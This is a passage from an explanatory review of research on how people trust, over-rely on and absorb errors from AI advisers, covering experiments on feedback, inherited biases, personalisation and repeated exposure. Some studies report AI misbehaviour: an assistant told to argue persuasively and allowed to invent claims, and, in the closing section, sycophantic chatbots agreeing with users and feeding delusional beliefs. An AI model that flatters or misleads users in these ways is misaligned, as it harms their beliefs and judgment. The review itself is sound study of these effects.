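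where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the projection. Such a person takes failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability, and success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability. This makes sense for a school pupil, but it can be badly wrong for an AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with an average of 67% for people. It failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard.

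The researchers then asked 222 participants to predict whether a randomly chosen person would solve a problem, and 911 to predict whether ChatGPT would, and paid them for accuracy. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that are harder for humans, although they should not have. Their expectations fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for people. Participants also saw how ChatGPT or the person had done on another problem. They lowered their expectations more after a failure on an easy problem, and raised them more after a success on a hard one.

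#### Sixty rounds of feedback

Dreyfuss and Raux next asked whether experience would correct this. They made two sets of problems, one marked blue and the other green. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to use people for the blue problems and the AI for the green ones.

Participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times, 30 for each colour. After each choice they learned whether their pick had solved the problem. They then made a final choice that applied to ten more problems of each colour. Some participants used an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, and the instructions described it much as they would a person. The others used the same AI presented as a "black box".

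| Final choice | Human-like AI (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for green problems only (best) | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |

With the human-like AI, a third of participants still chose the AI for everything after 60 rounds. Doing so would lower their expected score on the final 20 problems from 14.4 to 13.2. The groups were small, so the size of the difference between them is uncertain.

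These participants were free to test the AI on both colours, so missing outcomes don't fully explain the mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux explain it as a Berk-Nash equilibrium, where a person settles on the best-fitting of several wrong hypotheses. Suppose a person uses the AI for everything and sees it solve 66% of both kinds of problem. If they are sure it does worse on green problems, they can't accept that the two rates are equal, and might settle on estimates of 80% for blue and 50% for green as the best compromise. The AI then seems better than people at both, so the person keeps using it for everything.

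The same reasoning can lead someone to reject the AI entirely. If they see it fail on easy problems, they may conclude that it has little ability and would do even worse on hard ones, and so stop using it where it would help most. In the model, using AI for only one of the two kinds of task is never an equilibrium, even when it is the best policy.

#### When odd mistakes drive people away

The mathematics experiment was set up to make overuse likely. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux found evidence of underuse. They used Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. It is usually accurate but sometimes answers the wrong question. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

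In one study, 905 current or expectant parents saw useless answers that a chatbot had given in real conversations. About half saw mistakes that a person might make, and the rest saw mistakes that seemed bizarre. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless, but the bizarre mistakes reduced trust 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen bizarre mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% went on to use the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the other group.

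Dewey was accurate overall, and a bizarre mistake was not especially strong evidence against it. But this experiment measured how parents responded to a few selected errors, so it doesn't show whether they would have regained their trust if they had kept using the chatbot.

#### What carries over to better AI

Current models are far better than ChatGPT 3.5 and would make very few mistakes on school mathematics. If an AI does better than people on both the blue and the green problems, using it for everything is the right choice. The success rates in the experiment are therefore weak evidence about whether people rely too much on current AI.

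The way people draw conclusions about AI is more likely to have lasted. It causes errors whenever an AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's, however capable the AI is on average. A user who sees a model solve a very hard problem may stop checking its work on easy ones, even if it still sometimes gets those wrong. As those mistakes become rarer, the user has fewer chances to notice that it was unwise to stop checking.

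### Advisers that are always wrong

Both explanations so far involve users who see at least some outcomes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users see none.

Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. Depending on the participant, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it changed participants' minds.

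The first two experiments included 123 and 128 students, and the fifth question was one they had been unsure about. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The third experiment included 420 students, some of whom were randomly assigned to get this feedback, and its fifth question was one that each student had answered correctly with high confidence. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded the participant in the fifth conversation.

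| Fifth question | Feedback | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference to how much people relied on it, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. With feedback, four conversations were enough to change that. But people still relied too much on the assistant that had always been wrong, and 61% of the unsure participants adopted its answer. When there are only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can choose the opposite.

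People's trust in the assistant started high and fell when they saw it make errors. In the second experiment, the assistant was about as persuasive with no verified record as it was after four confirmed successes in the first. Jones and colleagues had expected people to distrust the assistant at first and to trust it more as it proved reliable.

#### Noticing an error without lowering trust

Participants without feedback had some sense of when the assistant was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer, but only 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Although they resisted many false claims, they trusted the assistant just as much in the last conversation. In the second experiment, they also reported afterwards that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the others, but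 this hadn't affected how much they relied on it.

Some earlier studies found that people can recognise a good adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues discuss an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) in which participants estimated the years of historical events. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable, even to someone who doesn't know the exact year. A choice between two answers gives the user fewer such clues, and an assistant that can give reasons for its answers may make a bad one sound plausible.

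People can also judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, which works if they are usually right. This couldn't work in these experiments, because the researchers chose questions so that participants were wrong half the time and the assistant agreed with them half the time. Judging by agreement could even mislead someone with a misbelief, because it would favour advisers who share it.

#### AI compared with human advisers

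In a fourth experiment, 263 adults discussed the questions with either another participant or a newer AI model, and everyone received feedback. Participants came to agree with the AI in 83% of all conversations and with human advisers in 65%. In the last conversation, 90% came to agree with an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People therefore seem able to learn from an AI's record, at least when they can see it.

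In all four experiments, the researchers told the assistant to argue as persuasively as possible, and it could make things up to do so. Assistants don't normally have such instructions, and no ordinary assistant is wrong every time. The results show what users fail to notice under extreme conditions, but they don't give a realistic error rate.

### Feedback that doesn't change the user's belief

Feedback worked quickly for Jones and colleagues' participants, but it seems to have been much weaker in another experiment. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten rounds of each. In every round, participants chose whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was correct, and estimated how likely the AI was to be correct in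 future.

On average, participants' beliefs about the AI moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. Participants also carried these beliefs from one task to the next, though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. A participant who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI started the next with 3 to 4 points more. This fits Dreyfuss and Raux's idea that people think of an AI as having a general level of ability.

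People's responses to feedback differed greatly between rounds. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that 67.3% of stated beliefs did not change at all after feedback. Across all rounds, beliefs moved by 0.49 points for every point that Bayes' rule required, compared with 0.95 points in the rounds where they did move. People therefore seem to have ignored most of the feedback and responded almost fully to the rest, rather than responding weakly every time.

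The 0.95 doesn't show that people reason almost perfectly once they pay attention, because looking only at rounds in which they changed their answers selects for larger responses. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove an unchanged belief. Suppose a user puts the AI's accuracy at 80% and gives that estimate as much weight as ten observations. After one more success, Bayes' rule would move the estimate to 81.8%, but a user who rounds to the nearest 5% would still answer 80%.

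Rounding probably doesn't explain everything. Some participants never changed their answer in any of the 30 rounds. They started about as far from the AI's true accuracy as the others did, with an average error of 29.5 points compared with 30.5, and the feedback they saw was about as surprising. By the end of a task, their average error was still 29.5 points, while the others' had fallen to 21.1. If they reported their real beliefs, they kept a wrong belief despite full and immediate feedback.

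### When feedback leads to the right amount of trust

These results conflict less than they seem to. Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their stated belief when the outcome was further from what they expected. Jones and colleagues created large surprises on purpose. Their first four conversations used questions that participants felt sure about, and they compared an assistant that was always right with one that was always wrong. When an AI is right 70% of the time instead of the expected 80%, each outcome is much weaker evidence, so users may need dozens of outcomes to notice the difference.

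The experiments also measured different things. Jones and colleagues recorded whether people adopted an answer, while Biswas and colleagues asked people to rate the AI's accuracy after every round. Someone might become more cautious about an AI without changing their rating. But Biswas and colleagues found that people with more confidence in the AI's accuracy were more likely to use its answers, so the ratings weren't meaningless.

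Prompt, clear feedback on each case is the best-supported way to help people adjust their trust in an adviser. It works best when the adviser is much better or worse than they expected. Telling people how accurate an AI is may help much less, as in Kovach and colleagues' experiment with photographs.

But feedback can also teach people to trust the wrong adviser. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies, with 1,351 participants in total, of repeated choices between lotteries whose odds participants didn't know. In the first study, people with experience of the lotteries tended to recommend whichever option did better most of the time, even if it was worse on average.

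An option that does better in most rounds can still earn less on average. Suppose one option always pays $10, while another pays $11 nine times out of ten and loses $20 the rest of the time. The second option does better in 90% of rounds but earns an average of only $7.90.

In the other four studies, participants repeatedly received conflicting advice from these experienced people and from an algorithm. Some algorithms recommended the option with the higher average payoff, and others recommended the option that usually did better. Participants learned to prefer whichever adviser, human or algorithm, more strongly favoured the option that usually did better. This often reversed their initial preference. The effect depended on how easily they could tell which adviser was right more often.

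In the made-up example, an algorithm that recommends the sure $10 gives advice worth $2.10 more per round. But the advice looks wrong nine times out of ten, so a user who judges advisers by how often they turn out right will learn to ignore the algorithm, even though the feedback is accurate.

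## Do people take on an algorithm's errors as their own beliefs?

Suppose an algorithm wrongly advises against lending to seasonal workers, and two loan officers each refuse such an applicant. One officer thinks the applicant would have repaid but doesn't want to override the software. The other has come to believe that seasonal workers are bad risks. The lender's records show two identical refusals. If the lender switches the algorithm off, the first officer starts approving seasonal workers and the second still refuses them.

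Experiments that count how often people follow an algorithm can't distinguish people who have adopted its errors as their own beliefs from people who are only following its advice. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask for people's own judgment before each piece of advice, take the advice away, or present a kind of case that the algorithm never advised on.

### Errors that remain after the algorithm is gone

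Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue with dark and light cells. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. After a practice test, some participants got help from a simulated AI. It was right about every kind of sample except those with 40% dark cells, which it always labelled positive. Participants could see this mistake by looking at the sample. For half of the participants, dark and light were swapped throughout.

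Two of the experiments, with 199 and 197 people, included a phase with the AI switched off. The table shows how often participants misjudged the samples with 40% dark cells.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 people | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 199 people | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 197 people | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 197 people | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

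People who had used the AI went on making its mistake without it. They also made the mistake more often as they kept using the AI, misjudging more of the last five misleading samples than of the first five, even though the evidence against it was on the screen each time. Noticing that the AI made errors didn't prevent this. In the larger experiment, 58% of those who had used the AI said they had detected errors in its advice, and in the other experiment 81% of participants did.

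Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. Participants may have stopped examining the samples closely and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. All the AI's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the rule "positive if more than about a third of the cells are dark". Someone who had learned this rule would also call a sample with equal numbers of dark and light cells positive. The AI had never labelled such a sample, and the instructions didn't cover it.

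In the unaided phases, people who had used the AI classified 58% and 74% of these ambiguous samples in the direction of its error, compared with 43% and 53% for people who hadn't used it. This supports the explanation that at least some of them learned a rule. Individual results varied widely, so the averages probably combine people who adopted the error almost completely with others who never did.

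Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the test with 86 medical students and found the same effect. According to figures in Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, students who had used the AI later misjudged 26% of the misleading samples on their own, compared with 1% in the control group. They classified 76% of the ambiguous samples in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 39%. On the remaining samples they did slightly better, with an error rate of about 0% compared with 2%. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single shifted threshold could explain both the damage and the improvement, since students who call more samples positive miss fewer true positives.

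The same ambiguity affects an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente on learning a hidden diagnostic criterion, whose data Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed. People who had practised with feedback on each case later got 56% of the hidden-criterion cases right on their own, while those who had practised with AI advice got 48% right. But the right answer in all of these cases was "positive". The feedback group did worse on the other cases (74% against 78%), so they may have learned the criterion or just become more likely to answer "positive".

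*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports a follow-up with 175 students, some of whom were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. While the AI was on, these students misjudged 13% of the misleading samples, compared with 29% for students given no information about its accuracy. After it was switched off, the figures were 7% and 19%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later experiment in the series, people who used the AI after a warning still made more errors than people who never used it.

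The students who received no warning estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and the two groups given information about its accuracy were further off. So the students who adopted the most errors also had the most accurate estimate of the error rate. A user can be right about how often an algorithm fails and still adopt its mistakes, because an overall error rate doesn't show which recommendations are wrong.

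### How a small human bias can grow

Vicente and Matute built the error into their AI, but in the main experiment of Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, the error started with people. Fifty of the paper's 1,401 participants looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants gave that answer 53% of the time.

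The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgments, and it called 65% of new groups more sad. The network amplified the bias because the judgments were noisy. As a made-up example, suppose 35% of the groups are clearly sad, 35% are clearly happy and 30% are hard to judge. People get the clear ones right and call 60% of the hard ones sad, so they answer "sad" in 35% + 0.6 × 30% = 53% of cases. If a network can't tell the hard ones apart, its best prediction for each is the more common label, "sad", so it answers "sad" in 35% + 30% = 65% of cases.

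Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the network on different labels. When the labels were correct except for a bias of three percentage points towards "sad", the network also had a three-point bias. When the labels were random with the same bias, the network classified every group as sad.

Another 50 people first judged 150 groups alone and said "sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. The first answers are the important measure, and 56.3% of them were "sad" over the 300 trials, rising from 50.7% in the first 50 trials to 61.4% in the last 50. The average shift was 0.84 standard deviations, which is usually considered large.

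#### Human partners and false labels

The researchers repeated the chain with people in place of the network. Fifty people saw the original participants' judgments and then judged new groups, calling 54.8% of them sad. They passed on the bias without detectably increasing it. The next 50 people saw those answers and didn't become detectably more biased.

In two further versions, the researchers gave participants a false label for the source of the answers.

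| Source of the answers | Label participants saw | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Shift of first answers towards "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points |

The two middle rows show that people can follow advice more often without their own beliefs shifting more. People who thought they were seeing an AI's answers followed them nearly twice as often as people who thought they were seeing a person's, but their own first answers shifted no more. What people learned depended heavily on the answers themselves. The network's answers were more biased and more consistent than people's, so the pattern in them was easier to pick up.

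A first answer isn't quite an unaided judgment, though, because participants knew that the network's answer was about to appear and may have tried to match it. Glickman and Sharot didn't retest participants after removing the network, and they leave open whether the bias lasts.

Seeing examples of an algorithm's output can shift people's judgments even when it gives them no advice. Another experiment used images from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants saw six faces at a time and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before looking at the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns instead went from 28% to 27%.

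### What people take from an accurate algorithm

The same kind of learning can improve people's judgment. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. After each estimate, they decided how much weight to give an algorithm's answer before seeing it. They did 30 trials with an algorithm that was always right, 30 with one that was about 25 percentage points too high on average, and 30 with one that made large random errors.

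With the accurate algorithm, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. In follow-ups with 50 people each, participants used only one algorithm, for longer, and both effects grew with practice. The accurate algorithm reduced their error by 3.6 points, and the biased one raised their bias to 5.0 points.

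Participants saw the algorithm's answer after each estimate, so they could treat it as feedback. This feedback corrected them when the algorithm was accurate, but led them to learn its error when it was biased. They had seen the dots for only one second, so they had little to check the algorithm's answer against.

Participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot found that the two had about the same influence. Asking users is therefore a poor way to find out whether an algorithm has changed their judgment.

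Bad advice can harm accuracy more than good advice improves it. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over no explanation.

#### Copying an algorithm's habits

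People can also pick up habits from an algorithm that is accurate overall. Noti and Chen tested when an algorithm should show people its risk score for a defendant, and recorded what people predicted before they saw the score. Each of the 1,096 participants made 50 predictions in steps of ten percentage points. People who never saw the algorithm's scores predicted zero risk 10.5% of the time. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who saw its score after every initial prediction almost stopped predicting it too. Their initial predictions were also much closer to the algorithm's overall. When the algorithm showed its score only in cases where it was likely to help, people still predicted zero risk 11.0% of the time.

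The algorithm avoided zero for a good reason. Its designers had trained it to minimise squared error, which heavily penalises a prediction of zero for someone who then violates their release terms. If the true risk is p, a prediction of 0 has an expected squared error of p, and a prediction of 10% has one of

p × 0.9² + (1 − p) × 0.1² = 0.8p + 0.01

Predicting zero is better than the alternative only if the defendant's true risk, p, is below 5%. Noti and Chen see the zero predictions as a human strength because people's predictions were more accurate than usual in these cases, but these may just have been the easiest cases. Whether giving up zero made users less accurate depends on how many of those defendants had a true risk below 5%.

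It is also unclear how much the participants learned about defendants. With constant advice, their first predictions were at least as accurate as the algorithm's 58% of the time, compared with 52% without advice. Ties count towards this figure, and someone who copies the algorithm's usual answers will often tie with it. First predictions improved only slightly when measured against what the defendants actually did.

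### Wrong answers that people feel sure about

An algorithm may also change whether people think they know enough to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI model that nearly always got these questions wrong.

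In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. Across the experiments, participants with no money at stake answered 27.5% of questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

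Putting money at stake helped a little. In some conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They consulted the AI less often and gave more correct answers than people who had the AI but no money at stake, but they still rarely declined. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, people with money at stake declined 7% of the time, compared with 39% without the AI.

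Most of these results concern reliance. Participants answered with the advice available. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't ask the questions again later without it, so we don't know whether someone who had copied the wrong colour for the turtle would have given the same answer a week later.

The confidence ratings come closer to measuring belief than the answers do, since people could have copied the AI's answer while reporting that they doubted it. The ratings also help explain why the financial stakes had so little effect. With money at stake, average confidence with the AI was 73.5. Someone 73.5% sure of an answer expects to gain 0.735 × 10 − 0.265 × 10 = 4.7 cents by giving it, so answering makes sense given that belief. But participants in this condition lost an average of about 6 cents per question.

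These people may have been wrong mainly about how accurate the algorithm was. A user who thinks the algorithm gets three quarters of film questions right will be about 75% sure of whatever it says about the turtle. Learning how often it actually gets such questions right would then correct the user's confidence in all six answers at once. But if people had come to remember the film differently, learning this might not be enough. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

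Marcoccia and colleagues chose both the questions and the model so that the advice would be wrong. Several stronger models often got most of the questions right, although all of them failed on the hardest one. The drop in accuracy therefore shows the effect of bad advice, not how often models give it. It remains untested whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is usually right.

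### Why a single session can miss an entrenched belief

If people use an algorithm once, a researcher can measure only their first reaction to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use. They define four effects that such trials should measure.

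Suppose a hospital studies its doctors for 100 days and compares their accuracy on the last day. Doctors who never had advice are right 70% of the time. Those who get it for the first time that day are right 80% of the time, and those who have had it every day are right 76% of the time. Doctors who had advice every day except the last are right 62% of the time.

| Effect | Comparison on day 100 | Result |
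|---|---|---|
| Global | Advice every day, against never | 76% − 70% = +6 points |
| Immediate | First advice today, against never | 80% − 70% = +10 points |
| Habituation | Advice every day, against first advice today | 76% − 80% = −4 points |
| Skilling | Advice until yesterday, against never | 62% − 70% = −8 points |

A one-day study would show a gain of 10 points, and a long trial comparing constant advice with none would show a gain of 6. Neither would show that the doctors had become worse at deciding alone.

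The global effect is always the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect, which leaves six possible patterns of signs if none of them is zero:

| Immediate | Habituation | Global | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Advice helps at first, and helps more with use |
| + | − | + | The benefit shrinks but remains |
| + | − | − | The benefit turns into harm |
| − | − | − | Advice harms at first, and harms more with use |
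| − | + | + | The harm turns into a benefit |
| − | + | − | The harm shrinks but remains |

If early harm turns into a benefit, users probably need practice before they rely on the algorithm for real cases. A shrinking benefit is harder to interpret, because users may be following the algorithm too readily or may have started to ignore it. Noti and Chen found some evidence that users start to ignore advice. Among people who got advice at random times, those who got it more often moved less towards it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing users to find out which is happening.

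#### What the skilling effect can and can't detect

The skilling effect comes closest to measuring changed beliefs, because it compares people who are all deciding alone. But it is averaged over cases, which can hide a false belief. Medical students who had used a biased AI later made about 25 percentage points more errors than the control group on the kind of sample the AI had got wrong, and 2 points fewer on the others. If the first kind made up less than about 7% of all cases, these students would make fewer errors overall, and the skilling effect would be positive even though they had learned a false rule. To find the false rule, researchers have to look separately at the cases the algorithm gets wrong.

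A negative skilling effect doesn't prove that the doctors hold a false belief either, because they might be out of practice or have stopped paying close attention. Testing people on a new kind of case can help identify a false belief, as the ambiguous tissue samples did, because such a belief produces errors in a predictable direction and lack of practice generally doesn't.

#### The design that measures all four

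Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design. Some people always get advice, and some never do. Others start without it and gain it at different times, while the rest start with it and lose it at different times. Comparing these groups gives an unbiased estimate of each effect in every round after the first.

Wang and Baiocchi also work out the group sizes that minimize the worst-case error in the estimates. With two rounds, each group's size should be proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons it is part of. Of the four comparisons, three include the people who never get advice, two include those who always get it, two include those who start late, and one includes those who stop early. Out of 100 people, about 31 should never get advice, 25 should always get it, 25 should start in round two and 18 should stop after round one, with one left over from rounding.

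Many trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether the same person sees advice. This design is inexpensive, but each person's earlier advice affects their later cases, whether or not those come with advice. Comparing the two kinds of case could therefore hide much of the harm. In Vicente and Matute's experiment with 197 people, those who had never used the AI misjudged 7% of the misleading samples. Those who started with the AI misjudged 37% with it and 33% afterwards without it, so comparing only these last two figures would suggest that the advice did almost no harm.

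Trials that randomize advice case by case can also underestimate how much people come to depend on an algorithm. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, users agree with the algorithm more often as they see more of its advice. For example, they might agree 50% of the time without advice, 60% when they first see it and 80% after long, constant use. In a trial that shows advice in a random half of cases, users get only about half the exposure, so they would agree about 70% of the time when shown advice. The trial would measure a rise of about 20 points, but the rise would be 30 points in a hospital that showed advice in every case.

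The double wedge needs more participants than a simple comparison of constant advice with no advice, because fewer participants contribute to the estimate of the global effect. It also assumes that users don't influence one another. That is doubtful in a hospital, where a doctor who picks up an error from an algorithm may teach it to a colleague in the control group.

The results of an experiment in schools also depend on how the data are analysed. Bastani and colleagues gave some mathematics classes access to an AI model during practice, and all students took an exam without it a few minutes later. The standard version of the AI raised practice scores by 14 percentage points, but exam scores were 5 points lower than in classes without AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data with methods better suited to the small number of classes (44). The gain in practice held up, but the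 estimated effect on the exam ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 1.5, so the lower exam scores could be due to chance. A version of the AI designed as a tutor raised practice scores by 36 points and made no detectable difference to exam scores.

### How long the errors last

The evidence that people take on an algorithm's errors is fairly strong for the minutes after they use it, but much weaker for longer periods. Vicente and Matute found the effect repeatedly, and Glickman and Sharot found something similar with very different tasks. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, however, participants worked unaided straight after the assisted phase, and for only 25 or 40 samples. Ten of the 40 samples were of the misleading kind, and the error rate on these didn't detectably fall between the first five and the last five.

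Most participants were students or people recruited online, with little reason to care about the answers and no experience of the task. They could check the algorithm's advice only against the instructions. A pathologist can compare it with years of cases and may later learn a patient's true diagnosis, but may also use the same algorithm for years, while the participants used theirs for about an hour at most. The researchers also deliberately made most of the algorithms err in the same direction every time. Such errors are easier to learn than the scattered mistakes of a good algorithm, so these effects may differ in size in ordinary use.

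A few reports come from medical practice. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and adopted them. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors found fewer precancerous growths without AI after using it routinely. The result might reflect lost practice or attention rather than a false belief, and the study lacked random assignment, so other changes could have contributed.

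Longer experiments have mostly tested AI meant to correct beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether information was true, with and without an AI to talk to. When they judged new items without the AI, their accuracy fell from week to week. The decline alone doesn't establish that the AI caused it, since people may also have lost interest.

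Corbett and Tangen followed 375 people with strong misconceptions about psychology for two months. Some discussed their misconception with an AI that argued against it, some read a textbook correction, and some talked with an AI about a neutral topic. Right after the session, the AI that argued against the misconception had reduced belief in it the most. Two months later, belief was still reduced more in both correction groups than in the neutral group. A single conversation with an AI can therefore change a belief for two months when the AI is right. None of these experiments tested whether an error that people pick up from an algorithm lasts as long.

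## What happens when the algorithm adapts to the people it advises?

Nearly all the experiments described so far used an algorithm that behaved the same way whatever its users did. Many real systems change in response to their users. A video feed adjusts to what a person watches, and a chatbot adjusts to what its user has just said. The next version of a diagnostic tool can be trained on the diagnoses doctors made with the current one. A user's mistake can then shape the advice, and that advice may make the mistake harder to correct or spread it to other people.

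### A feed that follows the learner's attention

*Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence* (Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner, 2025) tested whether personalisation can mislead people about a subject they have no opinion about yet. Over 128 trials, participants learned to sort pictures of alien creatures into eight categories, based on six features such as brightness and curvature. Grey boxes hid the features until participants clicked on them. According to *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* (Dolan, 2025), the researchers recruited 343 people online and analysed data from 200.

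A control group saw all eight categories equally often and had to look at every feature. Another group chose which categories to study. Three more groups saw creatures picked by a simplified version of YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which kept a running estimate of how likely the participant was to uncover each feature:

estimated probability = (times uncovered + 1) ÷ (creatures seen + 2)

The doctor with the uniform prior used this same rule to judge a new treatment. The algorithm used these estimates to predict how many features the participant would uncover on each of 32 possible creatures. It then showed one of the 12 creatures with the highest predictions, chosen at random with better odds for higher predictions. In one of the three groups, it also revealed each creature's features in the order the participant had favoured so far.

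This algorithm was designed to maximise clicks, whereas the one that picked tests for a doctor was designed for accuracy. The click-maximising algorithm never showed a false example, but it left out many true ones. In the three personalised groups, 109 of 120 people had not seen all eight categories by the end of the learning phase. People who chose their own categories sampled all eight about evenly. The personalised groups also looked at fewer features than the other groups did, and their attention narrowed further as the session went on.

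In a later test, the personalised groups confused the categories more than the control group did. The data were between 4 and 30 times as probable if personalisation distorted what people had learned as if it made no difference, depending on the group and the set of categories. The evidence was weaker for the share of correct answers, where this ratio ranged from 1.4 to 10. A different test, in which participants judged whether two creatures belonged together, showed no clear harm. The supplement covers another set of categories that even the control group couldn't learn properly.

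Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. In an exploratory analysis, people in the personalised groups were surprisingly confident in their wrong answers about categories they had hardly seen. Bahg says in SciTechDaily's *How your online feed gives you the illusion of knowing more* that they were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Bahg, Day and Galdo suggest a reason in a conference abstract. If learners assume that the features they haven't looked at resemble the ones they have, an unfamiliar creature will seem familiar.

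There is similar evidence from social media. Jason Burton and colleagues found that a personalised ranking based on engagement, like those on Facebook and X, made participants' beliefs less accurate and more polarised, according to a University of Copenhagen press release, *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*.

Learners might be less confident if they knew about the selection. In *When Personalization Backfires*, Zhong and Deng showed 200 people the same product reviews, telling some that they were a summary of all reviews and others that they were filtered to match the reader's preferences. Those who thought the reviews were filtered were less confident in their decisions. This doesn't show that their decisions were better, since everyone read the same reviews.

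Personalisation can also do what its designers want. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* reports a randomised trial with 7,750 Indian children learning English, in which personalisation increased use of the personalised section of an app by 60%. But the algorithm in the alien experiment also aimed to increase engagement, so this increase doesn't show whether the children learned more.

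### Chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot can adapt to its user within a single conversation by agreeing with what the user says. This tendency, called *sycophancy*, arises partly because developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how a sycophantic chatbot affects a user who reasons perfectly. The work was prompted by reports of people who became certain of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. A support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 such cases.

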